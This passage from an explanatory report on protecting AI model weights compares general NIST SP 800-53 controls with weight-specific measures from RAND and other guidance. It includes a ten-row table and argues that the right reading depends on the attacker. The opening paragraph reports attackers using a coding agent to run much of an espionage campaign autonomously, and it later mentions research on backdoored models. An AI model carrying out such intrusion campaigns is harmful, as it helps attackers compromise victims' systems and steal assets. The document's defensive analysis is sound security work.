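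The behavior that made the most dangerous attackers dangerous had no ATT&CK technique number. One group, which received the maximum risk score of 100, had Anthropic's coding agent run much of an espionage campaign on its own. The group used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to how the group had the agent link the steps and decide what to do next.

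This matters for the derived list even though the study isn't about Anthropic's own security. If the thief in the worked example used such an agent, the technique numbers and the 51 controls might stay the same, but the attack could move much faster. A rule that staff must investigate an alarm within a day could be adequate against human hackers but useless against an agent that gets from a stolen password to the weights in an hour. The mapping wouldn't show that the developer needs to change the values it fills in.

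### Ten measures side by side

The table lists ten measures from the AI-specific guidance and shows whether each appears in SP 800-53 and on the derived list. Confidential computing, the fifth measure, keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it.

| Measure | In SP 800-53 | On the derived list | Where the guidance gets it |
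|---|---|---|---|
| Few, hardened interfaces to the weights | Partly, in AC-6 and CM-7(5) | AC-6 and CM-7 | RAND's SL3, against insiders |
| Approval by two people | AC-3(2) | Only AC-3 | RAND's SL3, against insiders |
| Limit on outgoing data | SC-7(10) | Only SC-7 | RAND's SL4; relies on the size of the weights |
| Isolated network for the weights | SC-7(21), SC-32 | Only SC-7 | RAND's SL4 and SL5 |
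| Confidential computing | Mainly SC-49 | Only related controls, such as SC-28 | RAND's SL4, with wide support from experts |
| Tamper-resistant AI chips | SR-9 | No | Thiergart and colleagues, against physical attacks |
| Staff vetting and an insider threat program | PS-3, PM-12 | No | RAND's SL3; US security clearances |
| Shielded, reinforced buildings | PE-19(1) for shielding; nothing direct for construction | No | US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence |
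| Tracking every copy of the weights | CM-12 | Only CM-8, an inventory of components | RAND's SL2, against theft of a forgotten copy |
| Limits on queries that could reveal the model | SC-7(10), as NIST tailors it | Only SC-7 | RAND's SL3; NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI |

SP 800-53 at least partly covers all ten items in the guidance, but the derived list doesn't fully cover any of them. For seven, the list has a related control that is too general, and for three it has nothing. Most of the gaps come from the Center's scope rules for the mapping, which exclude control enhancements and whole control families.

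A control can also be in the catalog but not help in practice. SC-49, for example, requires hardware to keep chosen parts of a system separate. In the SL5 overlay, an AI chip must therefore be able to block its host computer from reading its memory. Thiergart and colleagues report that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips this protection still depends on the host's main processor. Developers can't solve this by tailoring the control, because nobody makes a chip that meets the requirement.

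### How much the general controls cover

One reading of the comparison is that general controls deal with most of the risk. NIST leans toward this view. It calls SP 800-53 a common technical foundation for AI systems and says organizations can manage these systems with methods similar to those for any other software. RAND provides some support too. Eighteen of its 38 attack vectors fall into ordinary categories such as unpatched software, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers. Its security levels also include general standards, with SP 800-171 (NIST's requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information) at SL3 and FedRAMP High at SL4. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed on only two points, one of which was the importance of sound, modern security infrastructure.

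The other reading is that the measures specific to weights matter most, and that a mapping misses them. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on preventing hidden backdoors in models, takes a similar view of existing standards. It urges NIST to develop voluntary security standards specifically for leading AI developers, with measures such as verifying that nobody has altered the weights. The underlying argument is RAND's warning that strong defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for gaps in another. For example, a developer with perfect patching can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

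The right reading depends mostly on the attacker. Against criminals who try many companies and steal whatever they can, well-implemented general controls probably provide most of the protection, and a developer that lacks them shouldn't start with shielded buildings. An intelligence service will probably get past some of those controls, but two-person approval and a hardware limit on outgoing data still protect the weights. The second reading is therefore more persuasive for the developer in the worked example, although nobody has published a test of these measures against an attacker that capable.

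Another reason not to leave the specific measures until last is that some of them take much longer to put in place. A developer can tighten access rules or enable multi-factor authentication in weeks, but chip designers have to build in security features before manufacturing begins, and a reinforced data center takes years to plan and build. A developer that finished the 51 controls before turning to the rest could by then have installed chips without the necessary security features in a data center that isn't reinforced.
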